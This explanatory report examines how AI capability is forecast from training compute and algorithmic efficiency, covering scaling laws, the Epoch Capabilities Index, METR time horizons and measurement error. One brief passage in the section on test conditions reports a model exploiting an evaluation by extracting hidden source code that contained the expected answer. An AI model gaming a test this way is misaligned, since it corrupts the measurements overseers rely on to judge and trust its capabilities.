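# Forecasting AI capability from compute and algorithmic progress: do the fitted relations hold out of sample?

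## How are AI capabilities forecast from compute and algorithms?

Compute-based forecasting predicts the capabilities of future artificial intelligence (AI) systems from two inputs: the amount of computation developers use to train them, and how efficiently training methods turn that computation into ability. Both inputs have grown fairly steadily for about a decade, so forecasters can extend them as straight lines on a logarithmic chart. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) list compute-centric models alongside expert surveys, prediction markets and plain trend extrapolation, and note that these compute-centric models increasingly shape expectations and investment in AI.

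### Compute and efficiency

A current AI model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training adjusts them until the model does well on example data. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites estimates of 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP for GPT-2 and 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4, a roughly ten-thousand-fold increase between two language models that OpenAI released about four years apart. *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research institute Epoch AI, reports that training compute for frontier language models (the most capable of their time) has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020. Laboratories also run many experiments before a final training run, and the compute used for these is called experimental compute.

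*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If a new method reaches the same result with a third of the operations, efficiency has tripled. One simple measure in the paper is the training needed to match GPT-2 at predicting text, which fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 times a year. Growth in efficiency is called algorithmic progress. Researchers mostly infer it as a residual, the part of the growth in capability that measured compute does not explain.

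Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, with efficiency set to 1 in a reference year. It is the number of operations needed to match today's model with the reference year's methods. Between GPT-2 and GPT-4, raw compute rose ten-thousandfold. Efficiency tripled each year for four years, a gain of about 80 times, so effective compute rose nearly a millionfold.

### Three ways to score capability

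The oldest output measure is the loss. A language model assigns probabilities to each next fragment of text, or token, and the loss is the average penalty for the probability it failed to put on the fragment that came. Lower is better. A scaling law is a fitted equation that relates loss, or some other score, to the size of the model, its data or its training compute. The best known is the one that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted in 2022:

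L = E + a/N^α + b/D^β

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain however large N and D became, and the other letters are constants that researchers estimate from finished training runs. If α is 0.34, the central value in a 2023 Epoch AI forecasting model, multiplying the number of parameters by ten cuts the second term to a little under half. Increasing D shrinks the last term in the same way.

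A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule, such as mathematics problems or software repairs. Benchmark scores are closer than loss to what users would call ability, but each benchmark can only distinguish models within a narrow range. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, point out that GPT-2 and its weaker predecessor would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, while two much later systems would both score near the top of WinoGrande, an easy test of common sense. Most benchmarks saturate within years or even months of their introduction, meaning that the leading models all score near the maximum. Measuring a long trend therefore requires combining many benchmarks.

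The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is one such way, and Epoch AI's *Overview* of the index counts 41 benchmarks in it. The method comes from educational testing, where examiners have to compare pupils who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for the score that a model should get on a benchmark:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(Y − d)))

Y is the model's capability, d is the benchmark's difficulty, and s is a slope that reflects how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. A computer estimates every Y, d and s at once from the whole table of results. In two of Epoch AI's examples, a model that moves from 140 to 150 on the index should go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, which has a shallow slope, and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, which is equally difficult but has a steep slope.

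Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. Only differences between models' scores are meaningful, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, so a score of 140 means nothing by itself. Epoch AI doesn't use data on compute or release dates to calculate the index, so any rise in the index with compute is not built into the method. Because Epoch AI estimates all the scores jointly, a model's score can change when new results for other models are added.

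Another approach measures capability in human working time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take on tasks that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR, an evaluation organisation, maintains the measurements. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, staff first estimate how long experts take on each task, mostly by paying experts to do it. They then run the AI system on the same tasks, fit a curve of success probability against human time, and find the duration at which the curve crosses 50%. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), which reanalyses METR's data, puts GPT-4's time horizon at about 4 minutes. METR puts GPT-5's at about 2 hours and 17 minutes.

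People often misread the measure, which describes the difficulty of tasks, not how long a system can run unattended. AI systems are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so the measure does not cover work in general.

### The common equation

Most of the forecasts in this field share one core, which Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, write as

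Y = F(A × C)

where Y is capability, A is algorithmic efficiency, C is training compute and F is some function that turns effective compute into a capability score. In economic terms this is a production function, an equation that gives the output obtainable from stated amounts of inputs. It is also an aggregate relation, because it links totals and indices and leaves out the particular experiments, datasets and engineering decisions beneath them.

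Suppose compute grows fourfold each year and algorithmic efficiency threefold. Effective compute then grows by a factor of 4 × 3 = 12 in one year and 12 × 12 = 144 in two. These rates are close to the ones commonly used. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) uses 4.1 for compute and 2.8 for efficiency. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) splits compute growth into two factors, 1.5 and 2.5, and multiplies them by 3 for efficiency to get 11.25, which it rounds down to 10.

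The choice of F depends on the scale for Y. Ho and colleagues assume that their capability score, the forerunner of the ECI, rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute:

Y = k log C + b

The slope k is the same for all models, and b represents the quality of a model's algorithms. Writing b as k log A gives Y = k log(A × C), the common equation again, so each tenfold rise in effective compute adds the same number of points. For the time horizon, Whitfill and colleagues arrive at a power law in which Y is proportional to (A × C)^γ, so each tenfold rise multiplies the horizon by the same factor. If γ is one half, a value chosen here only to simplify the arithmetic, the 144-fold rise in the example would lengthen a one-hour horizon to twelve hours. The two forms are compatible if equal steps on the index correspond to equal multiples of the horizon. Epoch AI reported such a correspondence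 when it launched the ECI, with about 5 points per doubling of the horizon.

This equation treats compute and efficiency as perfect substitutes, because only their product, A × C, appears in it. A laboratory that uses 12 times the compute with old methods should get the same capability as one that uses 4 times the compute with methods 3 times as efficient. Anything else that raises capability must be counted in A or left out, including post-training, the further tuning that developers apply after the main training run. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that effective compute grew by a factor of between 100,000 and 1 million from GPT-2 to GPT-4 if post-training is excluded, and closer to 10 million if it is included.

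### From growth to a date

To get a date from the equation, a forecaster also needs a threshold, meaning the effective compute at which the milestone should arrive, and a forecast of each input. If the milestone needs 10,000 times today's effective compute, and effective compute grows 12-fold a year, the wait is about 3.7 years. If the true threshold is ten times higher, the milestone arrives only about eleven months later, because growth is exponential. A slowdown in the inputs causes a longer delay. If compute grows 2-fold a year rather than 4-fold, while efficiency still grows 3-fold, the wait becomes 5.1 years.

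Even that may be too short, because efficiency growth may also slow when compute growth slows. Whitfill and colleagues assume that algorithmic progress comes from experiments, which need compute, and that the growth rate of efficiency eventually becomes proportional to that of experimental compute. Under that assumption, halving compute growth on the logarithmic scale, from 4× to 2× a year, also halves efficiency growth, from 3× to about 1.7× a year, and the wait in the example doubles to 7.4 years. Their model does not include research labour, human or automated, as a limiting input, a choice they acknowledge is contestable.

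Epoch AI's 2023 model, for example, estimated when "transformative AI" would arrive, meaning AI that would bring a change comparable to the industrial revolution. The forecasters projected spending on the largest training run, up to a ceiling set by world output, and multiplied it by the computation a dollar would buy to get physical FLOP. They multiplied this by projected algorithmic progress to get effective FLOP, and counted transformative AI as achieved once effective FLOP passed a threshold. They set the threshold by extrapolating a scaling law to the point where an expert judge would need to read a very long passage to tell the model's writing from a human expert's. Because all these quantities were uncertain, they ran the calculation many times with values drawn at random from assumed distributions. They took the share of runs past the threshold in a given year as the probability that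 transformative AI would have arrived by then. The median year was 2029, with a 10% probability of arrival before 2025 and a 10% probability after 2084. Several of the distributions, including the one for how much text the judge needs, came from a poll of Epoch AI's staff.

### What the forecasts predict

People use the phrase "AI forecast" for at least four different things, and evidence about one of them transfers poorly to the others.

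In the narrowest kind of forecast, a laboratory trains several small models with one recipe, fits a scaling law to their losses and predicts the loss of a larger model trained with the same recipe. It knows the inputs exactly because it chooses them.

Forecasting a benchmark score requires an additional step, predicting performance on particular tasks from loss or compute. This step is harder because scores follow an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at the bottom, so early results on a hard test are little help in predicting where the steep part begins.

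Forecasts of the best model at a future date drop the assumption of a fixed recipe, since that model may come from any laboratory and use methods not yet invented. Ho and colleagues projected that the highest score on their capability scale would rise by 0.55 units a year, reaching about 4.4 in October 2028. On this scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. They extrapolated from time alone, tacitly assuming that the inputs would keep growing as before. Whitfill and colleagues included compute explicitly. Using OpenAI's reported plans for compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028, they projected that a one-month time horizon at 50% success would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029.

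The last kind of forecast gives an arrival date for some advanced form of AI. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" is an early and influential example. More recently, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) gives dates for the full automation of coding and for superintelligence. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) makes a similar forecast with 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. These dates can depend as much on how the target is defined as on the trend. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2047, but expected the full automation of labour only by 2116. The survey did not use compute, but anyone building a compute-based model must also choose which threshold to forecast.

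### Fit, prediction and backtests

The simplest check on a fitted relation is its in-sample fit, which is how closely the curve matches the data used to choose it. A good in-sample fit is easy to get, because adding a parameter to a least-squares model never worsens the fit, even when the parameter captures only noise. METR gives this as one reason for preferring its model with fewer parameters. Out-of-sample prediction is a harder test, in which the researcher scores the relation on data not used to choose or fit it.

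A backtest checks a forecasting relation against outcomes that are already known. The researcher fits the relation to earlier or smaller models and scores its predictions of later or larger ones. Ho and colleagues used two designs, which test different things. In the first, they fitted a line from capability score to time horizon on a random sample of about 60% of the models and validated it on the other 40%. Both groups contain old and new models, so this mostly tests whether the line holds within the range of the data. In the second, they fitted the trend to data up to September 2024 and extended it over the following year, which is much closer to real forecasting.

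In a backtest, unlike in a true forecast, the researcher already knows the outcome and may have chosen a form of equation that fits it. A backtest can also include later data indirectly if it uses today's ECI values for 2023 models, because newer results helped set those values.

Forecasts also differ in whether they predict their inputs. A conditional forecast takes future inputs as given, for example by estimating capability if effective compute grows 144-fold. Whitfill and colleagues built a web application for conditional forecasts, in which the user supplies any path for compute and gets back a path for the time horizon. An unconditional forecast also predicts the inputs. When the same researchers adopted OpenAI's spending plans, their forecast became unconditional, since its dates now depended on the plans as well as on the equation. The statistics textbook chapter *Forecasting with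 regression* makes much the same distinction between ex-post forecasts, which use the actual later values of the predictors, and ex-ante forecasts, which are made without them.

Suppose the forecaster in the earlier example predicts a 144-fold rise in effective compute over two years, but compute only doubles each year. Effective compute then rises 4 × 9 = 36-fold, and the predicted capability does not appear. The unconditional forecast was wrong, but F may still be sound. We can test F by putting 36 into the equation in place of 144 and comparing the result with what happened. A wrong F can also produce the right date, if an overestimate of compute cancels out an underestimate of its effect. A conditional test avoids both problems, provided the actual inputs are known. This is possible for compute, at least in principle. It is harder for efficiency, because if A is inferred from the same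 capability being tested, the equation will give the right answer whatever F is.

Forecasters often lack data on the actual inputs because developers treat many of them as trade secrets. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) audited the public evidence and found no estimate of training compute for most of the closed systems examined. The output is a score that researchers construct from whichever tests exist. Because these quantities are partly unmeasured, it is unclear whether a relation between them can be trusted beyond the data used to fit it.

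## Which of the inputs and outputs are measured?

In the common equation, researchers can measure only training compute and capability, and they infer algorithmic efficiency from these. A fuller model would also include experimental compute, research labour and data. Training compute has the clearest unit and the best public record of all the inputs, but even that record has large gaps.

### Training compute

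Developers sometimes publish a model's training compute, but more often outsiders have to estimate it. One method is to count operations. Training a standard language model takes about six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter per token, so a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens needs about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This method works for most open-weight models, because their developers release the parameters and usually state the number of training tokens.

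For closed models, which outsiders can use only through the developer's service, N and D are usually secret. Analysts then work from the hardware:

compute = number of chips × peak speed of a chip × share of peak speed achieved × training time

Ten thousand chips with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second, running at 40% of that speed for 90 days, perform about 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The analyst may have to guess all of these numbers except the peak speed, and the errors multiply. Suppose the typical error is 0.2 orders of magnitude for the number of chips, 0.2 for the training time and 0.1 for the share of peak speed. If the errors are independent, the typical error of the product is √(0.2² + 0.2² + 0.1²) = 0.3 orders of magnitude, or a factor of two. A 90% interval would then run from about a third of the estimate to three times the estimate. Epoch AI maintains the main public database of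 such estimates and, according to its *Changelog*, has defined its confidence labels by 90% intervals since June 2024.

Costa examined how often a compute estimate and a capability measurement exist for the same system. The audit covers 62 selected systems up to 12 August 2026, of which 27 are closed and 35 open-weight. All the open-weight systems have a compute estimate, but 19 of the closed ones do not, including every closed release from 2026 in the sample. METR has measured time horizons for 26 of the closed systems and none of the open-weight ones. Only seven systems in the sample have both measures and can be used to fit time horizon against compute. Disclosure also depends on the developer and the period, so those seven are a poor guide to the systems that forecasters most want to predict.

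The audit is a single-author preprint. Costa chose the systems partly because the planned analysis needed them, so the percentages describe that sample and not the whole field. The main counts are broadly consistent with what METR and Epoch AI have published. METR analysed 20 models on its current tasks in March 2026, so the audit's count of 26 by August is plausible. Ho and colleagues, using Epoch AI's data, found enough models with known compute and a shared training recipe in only three families, all from Meta's open-weight Llama series. The count of seven depends on using only the current version of METR's measure. The older version covered 33 models, including GPT-2 and GPT-3, and would supply more pairs, though on a somewhat different scale.

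Costa also reports that 52 of the 71 quantitative results in the audit, or 73%, come from METR. These are apparently the 26 systems counted twice, once for the horizon at 50% success and once for the horizon at 80%. Counting each system once would reduce METR's share to 26 of 45, or 58%. The audit would still depend heavily on one organisation, whose results share tasks and fitting choices and so may share errors.

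### Experimental compute, labour and data

Laboratories do not routinely publish how much compute they use for experiments. METR had unusual access when it studied the effect of AI on research inside Anthropic in November 2026. The blogger thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic still redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks from the published version.

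Research labour could once be measured roughly by counting staff, but it now includes AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with tools and little supervision. The Russian-language news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) summarises figures released by OpenAI. Agents' working time rose from 0.5 to 5.7 "agent workdays" per researcher per day, where a workday is eight hours of continuous running. But the agents succeeded in 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs and only 25% of those that involved writing code for running and serving models, so an agent workday does not correspond to a fixed amount of research.

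OpenAI also asked 101 research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their coding agents. The median answer was 40% of their team's staff or 30% of its compute. These answers give a rough exchange rate between agents, people and compute, but they are opinions rather than measurements of the agents' effect on output.

METR's study of Anthropic approached labour indirectly, by estimating how much faster progress had become. Its central estimate was about twice the earlier rate, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times. Part of the evidence was the growth of Anthropic's scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), so a forecaster who used this speed-up as an input and the ECI as the output would have some of the same data on both sides of the equation.

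Data quality has no accepted unit. Token counts measure quantity and omit the compute used to produce the text. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, usually larger one. The smaller model benefits from the larger model's training, but its compute figure does not include that training. Ho and colleagues excluded known distilled models from their main analysis, but they note that developers often do not disclose distillation and that OpenAI's o3 may have been partly distilled from GPT-4.5. They also could not tell how much machine-generated text recent models had learned from. Their measure of algorithmic quality includes any gain from such data.

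### Inference compute and test conditions

Letting a model reason for longer or try several times can raise its score without changing its training compute, because the extra computation is inference compute, which the model uses when it answers. Costa therefore treats a benchmark result as depending on the model and on the test version, prompting method, inference budget, judge and date. Scores in public tables seldom share all of these conditions. The results that Ho and colleagues took from outside sources generally came from different set-ups, and where a model had several results, they used the highest.

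The software used to run a model can also affect its measured capability. When METR (2026) moved to a new evaluation system, it ran five models on the same tasks under both systems. GPT-4o's time horizon fell from 9.2 minutes under the old system to 6.0 under the new one, and o3's fell from 94 to 78. Both models had significantly higher average task scores under the old system.

Cheating is a newer difficulty. In METR's (2026) evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated attempts to exploit the test. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. Near the limit of the test, scoring such attempts differently can change the result considerably.

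### How the ECI infers ability and difficulty together

The ECI rates a benchmark as hard if capable models do badly on it, and a model as capable if it does well on hard benchmarks. Because these definitions are circular, the estimates rely on models that have been tested on several of the same benchmarks.

Suppose for now that two benchmarks, X and Y, both have a slope of 1. Model A scores 50% on X, so under the index's formula its capability equals X's difficulty. Model B scores 80% on X, which puts it ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 units above A. B scores 20% on Y, so Y's difficulty must be 1.39 units above B, or 2.77 above A. A's expected score on Y is therefore 1/(1 + e^2.77), about 6%, although nobody has tested A on Y.

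The slopes are also unknown. If Y's slope were 2, B's score of 20% would place Y only 0.69 units above B. A third model tested on both benchmarks can distinguish the two cases, because the results on X give its distance from B, and Y's slope has to reproduce that distance. With many models and noisy scores, no set of values reproduces every result exactly. The joint fit, which also estimates each benchmark's noise, therefore yields a range of plausible values. Epoch AI reports the mean for each model with a 90% interval.

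The method relies on the same models being tested on different benchmarks, but the original data set had only 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairs. Scores close to 0% or 100% give little information about how far a model is from a benchmark's difficulty, so Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%. When nearly every model fails a new benchmark, the estimate of its difficulty is very uncertain, and Ho and colleagues think it is probably too high.

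The index combines abilities that do not always improve together into a single number. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its index score predicted on a coding benchmark, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on an image-based geography test. The mix of benchmarks therefore affects the ranking. For example, splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would give it about twice the weight.

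### Why the scale is a choice

The scores do not determine the zero or the unit of the index. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty leaves all the expected scores unchanged, as does doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which put GPT-5 at 2.65. Epoch AI now fixes the index values of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 instead, so these two models have no error bars, and every other model's interval describes the uncertainty in its position relative to them.

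The spacing between models is also a choice, based on the assumption that every benchmark has the same S-shaped curve apart from its position and steepness. Stretching the upper half of the scale and bending the curves to match would leave every expected score unchanged. Epoch AI describes the index as linear, so that in theory a gain of 10 points is equally "impressive" anywhere on it. The test results alone cannot establish this, because it depends on the assumed curve.

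The time horizon makes the consequence easy to see. Ho and colleagues fitted this conversion from their capability score C to the horizon in minutes:

horizon = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

GPT-4, with a score of 1.60, gets a horizon of about 4 minutes. A model halfway between GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the capability scale gets 26 minutes, and GPT-5 gets about 3 hours. The two steps are equal on that scale, but the second adds seven times as many minutes as the first. Progress that forms a straight line on the capability scale therefore forms a steep curve when plotted in minutes, and both charts are correct.

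Both scales rank the models in the same order, but extending a straight-line trend gives a different date for reaching a given threshold on each scale, because a straight line on one is a curve on the other. The shape of the trend can also depend on how a time horizon is defined. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* replaces the fixed 50% success rate with the reliability of humans on the same tasks. The resulting horizon rises much more steeply, and the post argues that it supports faster-than-exponential growth better than METR's version does.

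### When METR revised its measure

METR's model of success has nearly the same form as the ECI:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is the time a task takes a human, h is the model's 50% time horizon and β is a slope. Human time replaces an inferred difficulty, so the measure is in units of time. The horizon still depends on which tasks are in the suite and how well METR knows their lengths.

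In January 2026 METR replaced Time Horizon 1.0 with version 1.1, which increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number that take humans eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR had timed successful human attempts for only five of those long tasks and estimated the length of the rest. The revision lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%.

Costa regressed the logarithm of the new horizon on that of the old for the seven models with values in both versions, and found a slope of 1.206 (95% confidence interval 1.021 to 1.390). A slope of 1 would mean that the revision multiplied every horizon by the same factor. At 1.206, a tenfold gap between two models on the old version becomes a sixteenfold gap on the new one. The same regression on the seven pairs in METR's January table gives about 1.26, but METR later corrected its 1.1 values in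 a way that would lower that slope. Costa's data were accessed in August, after the correction. Seven models is a small sample and the interval barely excludes 1, but the direction agrees with METR's finding that horizons grew about 20% faster on the new version. An equation fitted to the old horizons would therefore understate the effect of compute on the new ones, even though the models are the same.

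In March 2026, METR removed a penalty on steep curves from its fitting procedure. The penalty had made the fitted curves too shallow, which generally lowered the horizons of weak models and raised those of strong ones. Removing it cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% (METR, 2026). METR's analyst then tested other choices that seemed equally reasonable.

Claude Opus 4.6, the highest-scoring model at the time, had a horizon of about 12 hours. When the analyst edited the data so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its horizon fell to 9 hours despite the better record. This happened because a few failures on easy tasks had been flattening the whole curve, and there were too few very long tasks to constrain its far end. Excluding the publicly available tasks reduced the horizon to just over 7 hours, mostly because the model had done very well on a handful of them.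 These changes stayed within METR's error bars, which often span a factor of two in each direction.

The task lengths are noisy too. The analyst estimated that 80% of individual human attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of staff estimates within a factor of four. The tasks that appear longest are likely to be overestimates, since the highest values in noisy data usually include some upward error. To estimate this effect, the analyst added artificial noise, measured how the horizon changed and extrapolated back to zero noise. This reduced Opus 4.6's horizon by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes. The adjustment is very uncertain, because adding that much noise sometimes left the horizon unchanged and sometimes more than doubled it.

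METR came to regard measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with these tasks. In September 2026 it assessed Claude Opus 5.5 with five separate tasks (METR, 2026). In November it revised its measurements again, with results reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Forecasters who want one continuous series now have to estimate how another set of measurements relates to the earlier ones.

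Horizons also differ greatly between kinds of work. METR (2026) reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that figures from research at OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons than the benchmarks suggest. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. This supports Naam's argument, but the comparison is rough, and OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they delegate as the agents improved.

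### What measurement error does to a fitted slope

Errors in capability scores mostly add scatter around a fitted line. Errors in compute also change its slope. Let x be the logarithm of a model's true compute and suppose that capability is y = α + βx plus noise. The analyst sees only an estimate, z = x + u, where the error u is unrelated to x and to the noise in y. Least squares divides the covariance of y and z by the variance of z. The error leaves the covariance at β var(x), but it widens the spread of z, so on average in a large sample:

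fitted slope = β × var(x) / (var(x) + var(u))

Suppose that true compute has a standard deviation of 0.5 orders of magnitude, so that most models lie within about a factor of three of the average, and that the error has a standard deviation of 0.3, as in the hardware example. The factor is then 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.09), or about 0.74. If a tenfold rise in compute really adds 10 points of capability, the regression gives about 7.4. Adding more models of the same kind does not reduce this bias, but widening the range of compute does. With a standard deviation of 1.5 orders of magnitude, the factor is 0.96. The bias is therefore worst in comparisons among models trained with similar amounts of compute.

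The formula assumes that the error is unrelated to everything else. If an analyst estimates a model's undisclosed compute partly from how capable the model seems, the error rises with capability, and the fitted slope can be too steep instead.

A slope that is too low can still be the right one for prediction. Suppose a new model from the same population has an estimated compute ten times the average. An estimate that high probably contains some upward error, so the best guess for the model's true compute is only 0.74 orders of magnitude above average. Its expected gain is then 7.4 points, which is what the fitted line predicts. Applying the true slope of 10 to the noisy estimate would predict a gain of 10 points, which is too high.

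This stops working when the error or the range changes. If developers begin to publish exact compute figures, a tenfold difference will correspond to 10 points and the old line will predict too little. If they disclose less and the error doubles to 0.6, the correct slope for prediction falls to 4.1 and the old line predicts too much. The line also fails when extrapolated. If the next generation's measured compute is 100 times the old average, nearly all of that rise is real, because an error of 0.3 is small beside two orders of magnitude. Capability then rises by 20 points, but the fitted line predicts about 15. The 5-point shortfall is roughly a doubling of the time horizon, by the conversion Epoch AI gave when it launched the ECI. A backtest on held-out models from the original population would reveal none of these failures, because those models have the same error and range as the data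 used to fit the line.

Underestimating the slope for compute also inflates the residual, and therefore the estimate of algorithmic progress. Ho and colleagues found a lower slope for the Llama 3.1 models than for the two earlier Llama families, and the lower slope led to a much higher estimate of algorithmic progress.

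## Does algorithmic progress have a single, stable rate?

Published estimates of algorithmic progress range from a factor of under 2 to about 60 per year. Some of that spread is noise, because the estimates rely on few models with uncertain compute figures, and some arises because researchers use the same name for different quantities. Recent experiments also suggest that the gain from a better method depends on the amount of training compute. If this is right, algorithmic efficiency has no single growth rate that forecasters can extrapolate.

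### Retraining and residuals

The most direct way to measure an efficiency gain is to train models with an old method and a new one to the same score and compare the compute used. If the old method takes 10¹⁸ FLOP and the new one takes 2 × 10¹⁷, the new method is five times as efficient. Researchers can hold the data and the test fixed, so little else should explain the difference. But every comparison requires a set of training runs, which in practice limits the approach to small models and to innovations that someone thought to test.

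The alternative is to take models that developers have already released and count whatever gain compute does not explain as algorithmic progress. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with the Solow residual, which economists use to measure technical progress in a whole economy:

residual = growth of output − s × growth of capital − (1 − s) × growth of labour

Here s is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital. Suppose output grows by 3% a year, capital by 3% and labour by 1%, and s is one third. The inputs then account for 1.67 percentage points of the growth, leaving a residual of 1.33. This residual, which economists read as rising productivity, contains everything that raised output apart from the measured inputs, along with any errors in measuring them.

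For AI, the equivalent equation is Y = A × C, where C is compute and Y is capability, measured on a scale that would rise in proportion to compute if methods never changed. Dividing Y by C gives A, so if Y rises 12-fold while compute rises fourfold, A, the residual, rises threefold. Economists can take s from national accounts, whereas AI analysts have to estimate how strongly capability responds to compute. The residual includes any error in that estimate, as well as the effects of better training data, extra inference compute and test questions that leaked into the training set.

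### Estimates from AlexNet to GPT-5

Hernandez and Brown (2020) estimated that matching AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, took 44 times less training compute by 2019, which means the compute needed fell by a factor of about 1.7 each year. Ajeya Cotra used this early estimate in her 2020 forecast, and *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites it.

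For language models, the standard figure is about 3 times a year. It comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, who analysed hundreds of models from 2012 to 2023. They used each model's parameters and training data in place of a single compute figure, and assumed that efficiency grows exponentially with time. A simplified version of this approach adds time, t, to the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues:

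L = E + a/(N e^(gt))^α + b/(D e^(ht))^β

The rates g and h describe how fast developers learn to do more with each parameter and each token. After t years, they can reach the same loss with N smaller by a factor of e^(gt) and D smaller by a factor of e^(ht), where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Training compute is proportional to N × D, so the compute needed to reach that loss falls at the rate g + h. If efficiency triples each year, g + h is about 1.1.

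The total rate of algorithmic progress is easier to estimate than the contribution of each part. Anson Ho, who led the study, explains in a February 2026 newsletter post for Epoch AI that most of the estimated gain usually came from data efficiency. Small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes shifted most of it to parameter efficiency, while the total stayed much more stable. The total is still uncertain, and its 95% interval, recalculated with newer data, runs from 1.5 to 64 times a year.

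The model also assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given date. This is clearly false, and Parker Whitfill has argued that it could bias the result in either direction. If laboratories with more compute also have better methods, the fit attributes some of the gains from those methods to compute. If laboratories with less compute compensate with better methods, the fit underestimates the effect of compute. Ho accepts that true growth might be as much as nine times slower than his study estimated, and calls this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

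In 2025, Ho and colleagues instead estimated the rate of algorithmic progress from their capability score, Y. They modeled the score as Y = k log C + b, where C is compute and a rise in b means better methods. If b rises by Δb, the compute needed to reach the same score falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k). To estimate k, they fitted lines to the three Llama families, with four models in each, and averaged the slopes to get 0.168. Among the most capable models that they did not believe to be distilled, b rose by 0.297 a year. They therefore estimated that the compute requirement falls by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year, with a range from 1 to 50.

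Most of that range comes from k. The Llama 2 slope of 0.20 gives a rate of 4, while the Llama 3.1 slope of 0.12 gives about 20, yet both nearly match the observed capability trend of 0.55 units a year. With compute growing fourfold a year, the Llama 2 slope implies that compute added about 0.28 units a year and better methods 0.26, for a total of 0.54. The Llama 3.1 slope implies 0.17 and 0.40, for a total of 0.57. Their predictions would diverge only if compute growth changed. If compute stopped growing, capability would rise by 0.26 units a year under the Llama 2 slope and 0.40 under the Llama 3.1 slope.

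The estimate also depends on the choice of models. When Ho and colleagues tracked the models with the best methods for their date instead of the most capable ones, the central estimate rose from 6 to 9. In his Epoch AI post, Anson Ho puts overall progress, including post-training, at about 10 times a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50, but says his answer might change from one day to the next.

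### How fast do others catch up?

The highest estimates come from Aaron Scher, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He measured catch-up progress, which is how quickly the compute needed to match an existing level of capability falls. For a series of scores on a ten-benchmark index, he tracked the least compute used to reach each score so far and fitted a line to each decline over time. His data covered models from 2023 to 2025 and included gains from post-training.

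The median across score levels was 16× per year. An average that gave more weight to the levels he trusted most was nearly 60×. His overall estimate was 20×, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

The method needs no assumed equation, but a single pair of models can produce an implausibly high rate. At one score level, the line fell 30,000-fold a year. In a more extreme case from the Epoch AI post, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used roughly a fifth of the compute. Sustained for a year, that rate would be an improvement of about 240 million-fold (5¹²). More likely, xAI, Grok's developer, used far more compute than the result required.

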